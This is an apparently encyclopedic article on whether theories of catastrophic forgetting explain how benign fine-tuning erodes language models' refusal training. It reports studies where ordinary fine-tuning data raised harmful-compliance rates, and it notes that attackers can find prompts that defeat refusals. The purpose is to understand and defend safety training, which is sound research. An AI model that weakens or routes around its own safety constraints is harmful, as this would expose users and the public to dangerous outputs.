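# Which theories of catastrophic forgetting apply to safety constraints

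## Forgetting and the loss of safety training

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on something a machine-learning model learned earlier, caused by later training on something else. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989, as did Roger Ratcliff in 1990. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) gives the modern version of the observation, which is that a network that keeps training in the ordinary way on new data typically becomes good at the new task and is no longer good at the old one.

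Since 2023, researchers have also used the term "catastrophic forgetting" for a practical problem with chatbots. A developer trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests, someone else trains it further on harmless material, and the model then refuses fewer dangerous requests. Most of the existing mathematical theory of forgetting was developed for much simpler models, and it is not clear that it covers the chatbot problem, despite the shared name.

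### How a model learns, and how it forgets

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the wanted ones. For a prompt $x$, a wanted answer $y$ and weights $w$, the usual loss is $-\log p_w(y\mid x)$, which is 0 when the model gives the wanted answer probability 1 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

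Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight grows, so each step moves the weights the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. The rule contains the present loss and nothing else. Whatever the network did well on other inputs survives only if the steps happen to leave it alone.

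Large networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. Many different settings of the weights then reach the same lowest loss, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent finds.

A model with only two weights can forget a task even when some setting of those weights solves both the old task and the new one. Let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the loss the squared error. Task A has one example, with input $(1,0)$ and target output 1. Any weights with $w_1 = 1$ give zero loss, whatever $w_2$ is, and gradient descent from $(0,0)$ arrives at $(1,0)$. Task B has one example, with input $(1,1)$ and target output 0. Training on B alone then lowers both weights by equal amounts and stops at $(0.5,-0.5)$. Task B now has zero loss, but the output on task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25. The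 weights $(1,-1)$ would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the training on B led to them.

That 0.25 is the forgetting. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, define it for two tasks as

$$F_1 = L_1(w_2^*) - L_1(w_1^*),$$

the loss on the first task after training on the second, minus the loss on the first task before. The reference point $w_1^*$ is the old-task optimum, the weights that minimise the loss on the earlier task. Measured from a true optimum, forgetting cannot be negative. In practice training often stops short of one, and later training can then happen to lower the first loss a little further.

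*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition, which averages over all earlier tasks and measures the loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. Using new examples matters a lot for safety, because refusals are useful mainly on requests that weren't in the training set.

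### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model answers almost anything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares models at successive stages of training and reports that base models have a refusal rate near zero, while their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests, refuse reliably. Safety behaviour is therefore added late in training, to a network that already works without it.

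The simplest refusal is a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Developers commonly train refusals in two stages, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes for OpenAI's models. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with wanted answers and minimises the loss given above. Drawing on earlier experiments, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that making about 5% of the training mixture refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

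In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A partial answer, a refusal that gives a reason, and a suggestion of something safer can all get the full safety score.

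In the models that outside researchers can study, refusals tend to use the same wording. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its answers opened with the same few words. On ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers. They also found that a model learns a fixed refusal in roughly 100 steps, about as fast as it learns an arbitrary unrelated sentence, and they argue that behavior learned this easily is also easy to overwrite.

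The results of their own remedy support that argument only modestly. Mistral-7B trained on varied safety answers that explain the harm in each request gave harmful answers to 11% of test prompts before further fine-tuning and 70% after. With the other training targets they tried, the rate after further fine-tuning was between 73% and 87%. Stock phrasing may worsen the loss of safety training, but most of the loss happened even with varied answers.

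### What benign fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset, to adapt it to a particular purpose. It uses the same loss and gradient descent, starting from the safety-trained weights. LoRA, a popular variant, reduces the resources needed by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. Benign fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that contains nothing harmful.

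Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published the first well-known measurements of how fine-tuning weakens safety training in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave maximally harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama-2-7b-Chat did so for 16.1%, up from 0.3%. The researchers suggested forgetting as a possible cause, along with an inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

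In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied the first suggestion directly, treating safety training as task 1 and a customer's data as task 2. They tried out methods from continual learning, the field that studies how to train one model on a sequence of tasks. They first trained the base model Llama-2-7B for safety on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that look harmful. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA, for three passes over the data, on one of three benign tasks: solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST2), or writing Python code. Finally, they tested the model on harmful prompts from three public test sets. The attack success rate is the share of answers that a separate model judged unsafe.

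| Method during fine-tuning | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC: penalty on moving weights important to safety training | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| LwF: penalty on changes in internal activations on the customer's data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| DER: stored safety examples, with the old model's outputs on them | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

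In the first row, 5,000 film-review sentences did little damage and 5,000 mathematics problems did a great deal, though neither set is related to dangerous requests.

Alssum and colleagues take the success of the remedies as evidence that the problem is forgetting. DER's success is weak evidence for that, because DER keeps showing the model safety examples, and continued safety training might well work whatever caused the damage. LwF provides stronger evidence because it uses no safety examples. It only pulls the model's activations on the customer's prompts towards those of the old model, yet on mathematics it does far better than EWC, which holds the weights themselves in place. EWC also did badly on the customer's task, with the fine-tuned model solving 8.5% of the coding problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

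Benign fine-tuning also weakens refusals in newer chat models, but the datasets responsible are different. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight models. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The datasets that weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals were general instruction sets such as Alpaca, and LoRA fine-tuning on them raised its compliance rate from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. GSM8K, which weakened refusals most in the earlier study, left them nearly intact in every model but one.

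Two differences between the studies could explain this. Cao and colleagues stopped their LoRA runs after 200 steps, while the settings Alssum and colleagues used imply about 3,000 steps for the mathematics data. Cao and colleagues also started from chat models that had been through their makers' full safety training, while Alssum and colleagues started from a base model trained on 10,000 examples. Neither study separates the effects of these two differences.

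Even within one dataset, some examples weaken safety training more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 12.7% when the examples were chosen at random, to 18.4% when they were those with the largest gradients, and to only 5.8% when they had moderate gradients.

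When fine-tuning weakens refusals, the knowledge behind them mostly seems to remain. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to tell harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds about as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened. A probe shows what information is present, not what the model uses, and some of the separation at the earlier position was also lost on requests from unfamiliar sources. Still, the distinction has not vanished, so "forgetting" here can only mean a rise in loss, which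 is what the formula for $F_1$ measures, whatever changed inside the model.

### Curvature, KL divergence and Fisher information

Much of the theory estimates forgetting from how far the weights moved and how sensitive the model was to the move. Three quantities recur.

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. The second derivatives of a loss form a matrix $H$, the Hessian, and near a minimum, where the gradient is zero, moving the weights by $\Delta$ raises the loss by about

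$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta.$$

In the two-weight example, task A has curvature 2 along $w_1$ and 0 along $w_2$. Training on B moved each weight by $-0.5$, so the formula gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.25 = 0.25$, which equals the forgetting found above.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

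The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal. If a model refuses some request with probability 0.99 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, the divergence is $0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.90} + 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.10} \approx 0.07$. Bach and colleagues applied this measure to whole models. Llama-3.1-8B's divergence from its safety-trained version was 0.14 after fine-tuning on the large-gradient examples and 0.06 after fine-tuning on the moderate-gradient ones.

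The Fisher information matrix joins the two ideas. It measures how strongly a small change of weights alters the output distribution, averaged over a chosen set of inputs $D$:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)^\top\right].$$

*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) shows that the Fisher information $F$ is also the curvature of the KL divergence at zero change, so a small change $\Delta$ in the weights produces an average divergence of about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. For a model with a single weight $w$ that refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, $F$ is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. Reducing $p$ from 0.99 to 0.90 requires changing $w$ by about $-2.4$. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.03 for this change, but the true value is 0.07, because the formula is accurate only for small changes.

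With the loss used for language models, the Fisher matrix $F$ can approximate the Hessian $H$ at a well-fitted optimum, so *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) writes forgetting as $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ plus an error that grows with the cube of the size of the parameter change $\Delta$. EWC builds its penalty from the diagonal entries of $F$. Both therefore depend on the data $D$ used to compute $F$. If $F$ is averaged over mathematics problems, it can be close to zero along a parameter direction that changes the model's answers to requests about explosives.

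### What a theorem about forgetting assumes

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove an upper limit on forgetting for an overparameterised linear model that trains on the same tasks in a repeating cycle. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, prove for a particular pair of linear regression tasks that enough surplus weights keep the error on the first task low, with no other protection. Zheng and colleagues assume only that the loss and its gradient change at limited rates as the weights change. Their bound therefore also covers nonlinear models, but it contains a term that depends on how the gradients of old and new tasks align throughout training.

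Each of these theories treats a task as a source of examples with a loss attached, and forgetting as the rise in that loss. Refusal training also starts with examples, in the form of prompts and desired answers. But the developer hopes to preserve a safety constraint, which requires outputs to stay acceptable on every input in some set, most of which nobody has written down. The loss on the training prompts is at best a proxy for that constraint. Alssum and colleagues, for example, state their aim as keeping that loss unchanged, but measure success by unsafe answers to other prompts. Whether a theorem about forgetting applies to safety behaviour therefore depends on which of its premises that behaviour meets.

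## How a safety constraint differs from a learned task

In the theory of forgetting, a learned task has a source of inputs $D$, a target output for each input, a loss that grows with the distance from the target, and weights $w^*$ that make the average loss as small as possible. A safety constraint has neither targets nor an average. It consists of a set of inputs $X$ and a margin $m(x,w)$, which measures how far the model's output on input $x$ is from violating the requirement. Weights $w$ satisfy the constraint if

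$$m(x,w) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } x \in X,$$

and the acceptable set $\mathcal{A}$ contains all the weights that do. If the requirement is to refuse every prompt in $X$ with probability at least 0.95, for example, the margin is the refusal probability minus 0.95.

| | Learned task | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | drawn from a source $D$ | every member of a set $X$ |
| Wanted output | the target | anything with $m(x,w)\ge 0$ |
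| Score for the whole model | average loss | smallest margin |
| Wanted weights | a minimiser $w^*$ | any member of $\mathcal{A}$ |
| Failure | the average loss rises | one margin falls below zero |

In the two-weight model from the introduction, training on task B lowered the output on task A's input, which equals $w_1$, from 1 to 0.5, a forgetting of 0.25. Suppose the requirement was only that this output stay at or above 0.4. The acceptable set is then the half-plane $w_1 \ge 0.4$, and the update satisfies the requirement with a margin of 0.1. If the limit is 0.6, the same update violates the requirement, even though the forgetting is still 0.25.

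Averaging the loss over prompts causes a second mismatch. If a model refuses each of 1,000 harmful prompts with probability 0.99, and one of those probabilities drops to 0.01, the average loss rises by 0.005, yet the model now answers that prompt almost every time. If all 1,000 probabilities instead drop to 0.96, the average loss rises by 0.031, over six times as much, but every prompt still meets the 0.95 limit.

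### Safety training as constrained optimisation

Researchers who design safety training already write it as a constraint. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score the helpfulness of a reply, $R$, and another to score its harmfulness, $C$, with $C=0$ at the border between safe and unsafe. Their stated goal is to maximise the average of $R$ subject to $C \le 0$ for every prompt and every reply the model generates. They then replace it, because guaranteeing safety for all possible replies is hard with reinforcement learning. The constraint they train on is

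$$\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where the average runs over prompts and replies and $d$ is an adjustable safety allowance. A multiplier $\lambda$ on the harm score adjusts during training, so that harm costs more when the average is too high.

A constraint on the average harm score lets very safe replies offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-prompt example with harm scores of $-10$ and $+5$. The average is $-2.5$, which satisfies the constraint, although the second reply is unsafe. They also started training from a model that satisfied the constraint even though nearly half its replies were unsafe, and training with the averaged constraint did not make it any safer. Their method instead averages $\max(C,0)$, where $C$ is the harm score. That average is zero only if no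 reply has a positive score, so safe replies can't offset unsafe ones.

Later work tightens the guarantee. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some data for a final test and return a model only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm score passes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model, because a low average can hide rare but severe harms.

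*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to the definition above. It requires the probability of a refusal to exceed one threshold on each unsafe prompt and stay below another on each safe prompt, and it gives every training example its own multiplier. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average constraint violation among the worst 5% of test cases was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an averaged constraint. The model refused all the harmful prompts held out from its training collection, and a classifier labeled 96% of its answers to a second collection of prompts harmless. In the paper's re-ranking task, tightening the averaged constraint did not remove the large violations.

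Even here, the constraint holds only "almost everywhere", so it may fail on inputs that have probability zero under a fixed distribution. Training also enforces the constraint on a finite sample, and Hounie and colleagues leave open how fast the sampled problem approaches the true one.

Some of the cleanest results in this literature concern output distributions rather than weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reduces the search over all possible output distributions to a search for one number, $\lambda$, when the scores for reward and harm are fixed and bounded. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that a real network may be unable to reach the ideal distribution. The gap between these results and real networks is wider for forgetting, because fine-tuning changes weights,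 and one weight change alters the outputs on many prompts at once.

All of these methods aim to make a model's replies safe in the first place, whereas Bach and colleagues constrain later training. Ordinary continual learning, as they describe it, minimises the new task's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. They would instead minimise the new loss subject to $w \in \mathcal{B}$, where $\mathcal{B}$ is a connected region of safe weights around the original model. They don't enforce this constraint directly, because their measure of the region takes a lot of computation and has no usable gradient. Instead, they select training examples as described earlier.

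### Four hard cases

A harmful request can have many acceptable replies. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a question about how car thieves work may get a broad overview of well-known methods, but a user who announces an intent to do harm should get a refusal. A margin built on the probability of one refusal sentence, as in Hounie and colleagues' experiment, would count a switch to a different safe reply as a violation. It is better to list what is forbidden. Let $U(x)$ be the set of unacceptable replies to $x$, and set

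$$m(x,w) = \varepsilon - p_w\big(U(x)\mid x\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest tolerable probability of an unacceptable reply. The tolerance has to be above zero. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some positive probability, so a model that samples from its full distribution can never meet the original constraint of Dai and colleagues if read literally. Its acceptable set is empty.

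If an update makes a model refuse more firmly, raising its refusal probability on a harmful prompt from 0.97 to 0.999, the KL divergence from the old output distribution to the new one is about 0.07. This is the same as the figure calculated earlier for a fall from 0.99 to 0.90. If the constraint requires a refusal probability of at least 0.95, the first update widens the margin and the second breaks the constraint. Measures of change can therefore bound the damage, but a large value doesn't show that any damage occurred.

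Firmer refusal can still break something else. A model that refuses harmless requests is also failing, and the threshold that Hounie and colleagues put on safe prompts is a second constraint pulling the other way. The acceptable set is then the overlap of two sets, and it shrinks when harmful and harmless requests look alike. Suppose a linear model refuses when $w\cdot x$ is positive, and must give at least 1 on a harmful input $x$ and at most $-1$ on a harmless input $x'$. Subtracting the two conditions gives $w\cdot(x-x') \ge 2$, and therefore

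$$\|w\| \ge \frac{2}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

If the distance between the two inputs is halved, the weights needed to separate them must be at least twice as large. If the same text belongs to both sets, no weights can separate the sets.

Some values, such as tact, are preferences rather than limits. Nobody can say how much tact is enough, and more is usually better, so a loss or a score describes it well and the ordinary definition of forgetting applies unchanged. The reward that Yuan and colleagues used, helpfulness times safety, falls between a limit and a preference. It works as a limit for severe violations, which score zero however helpful the reply is. But a borderline reply with safety 0.8 and helpfulness 1 scores 0.8, higher than a fully safe reply with helpfulness 0.7, so in that range the formula trades safety for helpfulness.

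### Two senses of "no distinct optimum"

The common claim that safety behaviour has no single best solution can mean that many settings of the weights satisfy the requirement equally well, or that the training loss has no minimum at any finite weights.

The evidence that many settings of the weights are equally good comes mainly from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took four open chat models, added random changes of increasing size to the weights, and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. Attack success stayed at its original level throughout a region around the trained weights, then rose abruptly outside it. They call this region a safety basin, and *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the set of perturbations, along two random directions, that keep the harm score under a threshold. Capability, by contrast, peaked at the trained weights and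 declined gradually on all sides.

Part of the flatness comes from the measurement. The models answered deterministically and a keyword search decided whether each answer was a refusal, so the measurement couldn't detect a shrinking margin until an answer flipped. Random directions are a mild test, since fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random. The basin also depends on the prompts. Slightly perturbing the weights often made the model safer against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Still, a constraint with some slack would produce this plateau.

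Ordinary overparameterised regression also has many equally good solutions, but they form a thinner set. In the two-weight model, the weights that solve task A exactly form the line $w_1=1$, and any step off the line raises the loss. The weights that satisfy the safety constraint form the half-plane $w_1\ge0.4$, which has an interior where small steps in every direction keep the constraint satisfied.

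The second sense is a property of the loss. In the one-weight model that refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, the loss on a harmful prompt, $-\log p$, is 0.01 at $w=4.6$ and 0.001 at $w=6.9$, and it keeps falling as $w$ grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some weights classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss drives the loss to zero while the length of the weight vector grows without bound, roughly as $\log t$ after $t$ steps. The vector's direction converges to the one that gives the largest margin for a given length.

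If the old loss has many minimisers, a theorem can still use one of them, such as the one nearest the starting point. If it has none, the theorem cannot refer to "the weights that minimise the old loss", and the real starting point is wherever the developer stopped training. Any formula that drops the gradient because it is zero at a minimum also needs checking. In the one-weight model at $p=0.99$, the slope of the loss is $-0.01$ and the curvature is 0.0099, so for a change of one unit the dropped gradient term is larger than the curvature term. A small change in training, setting the target probability to 0.99 instead of 1, would restore a finite minimum at exactly $p=0.99$ but leave the acceptable set as wide as before.

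### Three senses of "unbounded" inputs

The inputs to a safety constraint are often called unbounded, which can mean that there are infinitely many of them, that their size has no limit, or that no fixed distribution generates them.

The number of inputs alone adds little difficulty to the mathematics. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different prompts of 100 tokens, but a theorem can cover them all without listing them. If a linear model's weights change by $\Delta$, its output on input $x$ changes by $\Delta\cdot x$, whose magnitude is at most $\|\Delta\|\,\|x\|$. For inputs with norm at most $R$, the change is therefore at most $\|\Delta\|R$, whether there are ten inputs or infinitely many.

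That bound fails when inputs can be arbitrarily large, because the output on the input $s\Delta$ changes by $s\|\Delta\|^2$, which exceeds any limit once $s$ is large enough. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023), which already treats a task as a set of acceptable weights, includes the largest input norm in its bound for this reason. A language model's token vectors come from a finite table, so their size is limited, and the length of the answer is the greater concern. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a drop of 0.01 on each of 1,000 tokens makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely.

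A theorem about averages can hold over infinitely many inputs, including very large ones, as long as the large ones are rare, but it fails when the distribution changes. Suppose a model answers one in 10,000 harmful requests in ordinary traffic. A user who finds the wording that works can send it every time and get a failure rate close to 100%. If no prompt becomes more than $K$ times as likely under the new distribution, the failure rate grows at most $K$-fold, but an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues on these grounds that alignment research must bound worst cases, under distributions that are "fat-tailed, sparsely sampled, and partly adversarial". The bound $\|\Delta\|R$ doesn't depend on the distribution, so it still holds against an attacker who can only use inputs shorter than $R$.

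### The objection that safety is trained as a task

One could object that these differences don't matter, because developers train refusals by minimising a loss on a finite list of prompts. On this view, safety training is a task in exactly the theory's sense, and the theorems apply to it directly.

Theories of catastrophic forgetting do apply to the learned task of refusing, where a theorem can limit the rise in loss on the refusal data. For example, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds a safety loss for fine-tuning that includes substitute safety data, and it measures safety against a fixed distribution of prompts and answers. Inferring from such a bound that the safety constraint still holds takes further steps, and each can fail.

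A low average loss over the training prompts doesn't rule out failures on individual prompts. A refusal probability below 0.95 means a loss above 0.051, so with an average loss of 0.01, up to $0.01/0.051$, or about 19%, of the prompts may have a refusal probability below 0.95. To rule out a single failure among 1,000 prompts from the average alone, the average would have to be under 0.00005. Extending the guarantee from the training prompts to all others requires an argument about how the model's outputs on different inputs are related, which a theorem about the loss on old data doesn't provide.

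The loss can also be a poor guide to the behaviour it stands for, even during safety training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both replies become less likely and other replies become more likely. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they used the method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model improved on the proxy task while the constraint weakened, but this wasn't forgetting, because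 no later task was involved.

The objection is right that safety training never put a model inside the ideal acceptable set. In their study of safety basins, Peng and colleagues gave each of their four unaltered chat models 520 harmful requests, and between 1 and 13 requests succeeded against each model (0.19% to 2.5%). A model can't forget safe behavior it never had, so it is fair to require only that the new model have a margin of at least zero on each input where the old one did.

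### Four premises to check

Whether a theorem about forgetting reaches even this narrower demand depends mainly on four premises.

Many theories measure how far the weights moved, or how much the loss rose, from a reference point, usually the old-task optimum. A constraint has no such point. The weights before fine-tuning can serve instead, but then the useful quantity is the distance from them to the edge of the acceptable set, which depends on the direction. In the two-weight model with the limit at 0.4, $w_1$ can fall by 0.6 from its starting value of 1, and $w_2$ can take any value.

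The theories also need a known set of old inputs. They either average over this set or use it to compute the directions in which changing the weights matters. Developers know the prompts they trained on but not most of $X$, and an attacker can look for inputs the developers left out.

The third premise is that the old and new demands are compatible. Its strict form, joint realisability, is that a single setting of the weights solves every task exactly. Compatibility is easier to satisfy when the old demand is a constraint rather than an exact target. If a new task required an output of 0.5 on task A's input, it would contradict the old target of 1 but not a lower limit of 0.4. Compatibility fails if the new data reward what the constraint forbids, which benign fine-tuning data should rarely do. Even when the demands are compatible, gradient descent may not find weights that satisfy them all.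 In the two-weight model, the weights $(1,-1)$ solved both tasks, but gradient descent stopped elsewhere.

Finally, most of the formulas assume that the weights change only slightly, or that the model's outputs respond linearly to any change. But a safety failure occurs when the model crosses a threshold, which may be some distance from the trained weights. On the plateau that Peng and colleagues measured, the attack success rate has almost no slope or curvature at the trained weights, so extrapolating from there would predict safety at any distance. The margin is a better quantity to approximate because it may shrink steadily even while the attack success rate stays flat.

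## Linear regression: forgetting as projection

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which a model forgets, and one of the few with an exact formula for the amount of forgetting. The model has weights $w$, its output for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$, and the loss is the squared error. Each task $m$ consists of a matrix $X_m$, whose rows are the inputs, and a list $y_m$ of targets. Evron and colleagues (2022) train this model on one task after another, each time until the loss reaches zero, and do nothing to protect the earlier tasks. They assume that each task has fewer independent inputs than the model has weights, so every task has infinitely many exact solutions.

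### Why each task acts as a projection

The gradient of the squared error on an input $x$ is a multiple of $x$. Gradient descent on a task therefore moves the weights only in directions made up of that task's inputs. The set of exact solutions is perpendicular to those directions, so training goes straight to the solution nearest to the starting point:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_t^{+}\,(y_t - X_t w_{t-1}).$$

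Here $X_t^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which converts a wanted change in the outputs into the smallest change of weights that produces it. For a single input $x$ with target $y$, the rule is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{y - x\cdot w_{t-1}}{\|x\|^2}\,x.$$

Stefan Kaczmarz proposed this rule in 1937 to solve systems of equations one equation at a time. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes it as the oldest published example of stochastic gradient descent.

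The next step needs joint realisability, the assumption that some single $w^*$ solves every task exactly. Then $y_t = X_t w^*$, and subtracting $w^*$ from both sides gives

$$w_t - w^* = (I - X_t^{+}X_t)(w_{t-1} - w^*) = P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*).$$

The matrix $P_t$ is a projection that removes the part of the error $w_{t-1}-w^*$ in the span of the new task's inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two-weight model from the introduction, the weights after task A are $(1,0)$ and the joint solution is $(1,-1)$, so the error is $(0,1)$. Task B's input is $(1,1)$. Removing the component of $(0,1)$ along $(1,1)$ leaves $(-0.5,0.5)$, and adding back $w^*$ gives $(0.5,-0.5)$, the weights found earlier.

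After $k$ tasks the error is $P_k\cdots P_1(w_0-w^*)$. A projection never lengthens a vector, so every task brings the weights closer to $w^*$ or leaves the distance unchanged. The model can still forget on the way, because a shorter error may point in a direction that matters more to an old task. Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average loss on the tasks seen so far,

$$F(k) = \frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|X_t(w_k-w^*)\|^2.$$

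The targets affect this quantity only through $w^*$. Everything else depends on the inputs.

### How two tasks interfere

Take one old input and one new input with an angle $\theta$ between them. After the old task, the error is perpendicular to the old input. Training on the new task projects the error onto the directions perpendicular to the new input, which multiplies its length by $\cos\theta$. The old task then sees only the part that points along the old input, which is a further factor of $\sin\theta$. The loss on the old task is therefore

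$$\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)\,\|w_1-w^*\|^2.$$

The factor in front is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at 45 degrees. At 10 or 80 degrees it is 0.03.

With several inputs per task, principal angles take the place of $\theta$. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in the span of the old inputs and any direction in the span of the new ones. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Evron and colleagues prove that, if $\|w^*\|\le1$ and no data matrix stretches a vector,

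$$F(2) \le \tfrac12\max_i\,\cos^2\theta_i\,(1-\cos^2\theta_i).$$

The factor of one half appears because $F$ averages over two tasks and the loss on the second is zero.

Their no-forgetting theorem follows from the same calculation. The model forgets nothing of the first task, whatever the targets, exactly when every principal angle between the two tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. For some targets, the model forgets nothing at any angle, because the old weights already solve the new task and training doesn't move them.

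The two halves of the theorem apply differently to safety constraints. At 90 degrees, the weight change is perpendicular to every old input, so the outputs on those inputs stay the same and any constraint on them survives, with or without a joint solution. At 0 degrees, the two tasks share an input direction, and the old output survives only because joint realisability requires the same output in the new data. Fine-tuning data containing a harmful request with a compliant answer would be at angle 0 to the safety data and would overwrite the refusal.

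### Equal forgetting, opposite results

Between those extremes, the amount of forgetting does not determine whether a constraint still holds. Suppose the old input is $(1,0)$ with target 1. Training from zero weights then gives $w_1=(1,0)$. The new input is $(1,1)$, at 45 degrees to the old one. Two different targets for the new input give two different joint solutions, meaning weight vectors that fit both examples.

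| | $w^*=(1,1)$ | $w^*=(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target on the new input | 2 | 0 |
| Weights after training | $(1.5,\,0.5)$ | $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ |
| Output on the old input | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared forgetting | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Constraint "output at least 1" | holds | fails |

Reflecting $w^*$ through $w_1$ turns any harmless case into a harmful one. The reflected target still solves the old task exactly, and the error changes sign while every squared quantity stays the same. A bound that covers all possible targets therefore can't be sharpened by considering which way the output moves, since it moves the wrong way in half of the cases.

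Such a bound is still useful when the constraint was met with some margin. If the loss on the old input is at most $F_1$, the model's output on it has moved by at most $\sqrt{F_1}$, so the constraint still holds if the margin was at least that large. In the example, a margin of 0.5 would have been enough.

Someone who knows the new data can do better, because the update rule gives the signed change directly. For an old input $x$ and a single new input $x'$ with target $y'$,

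$$x\cdot(w_2-w_1) = \frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x'\|^2}\,(y'-x'\cdot w_1).$$

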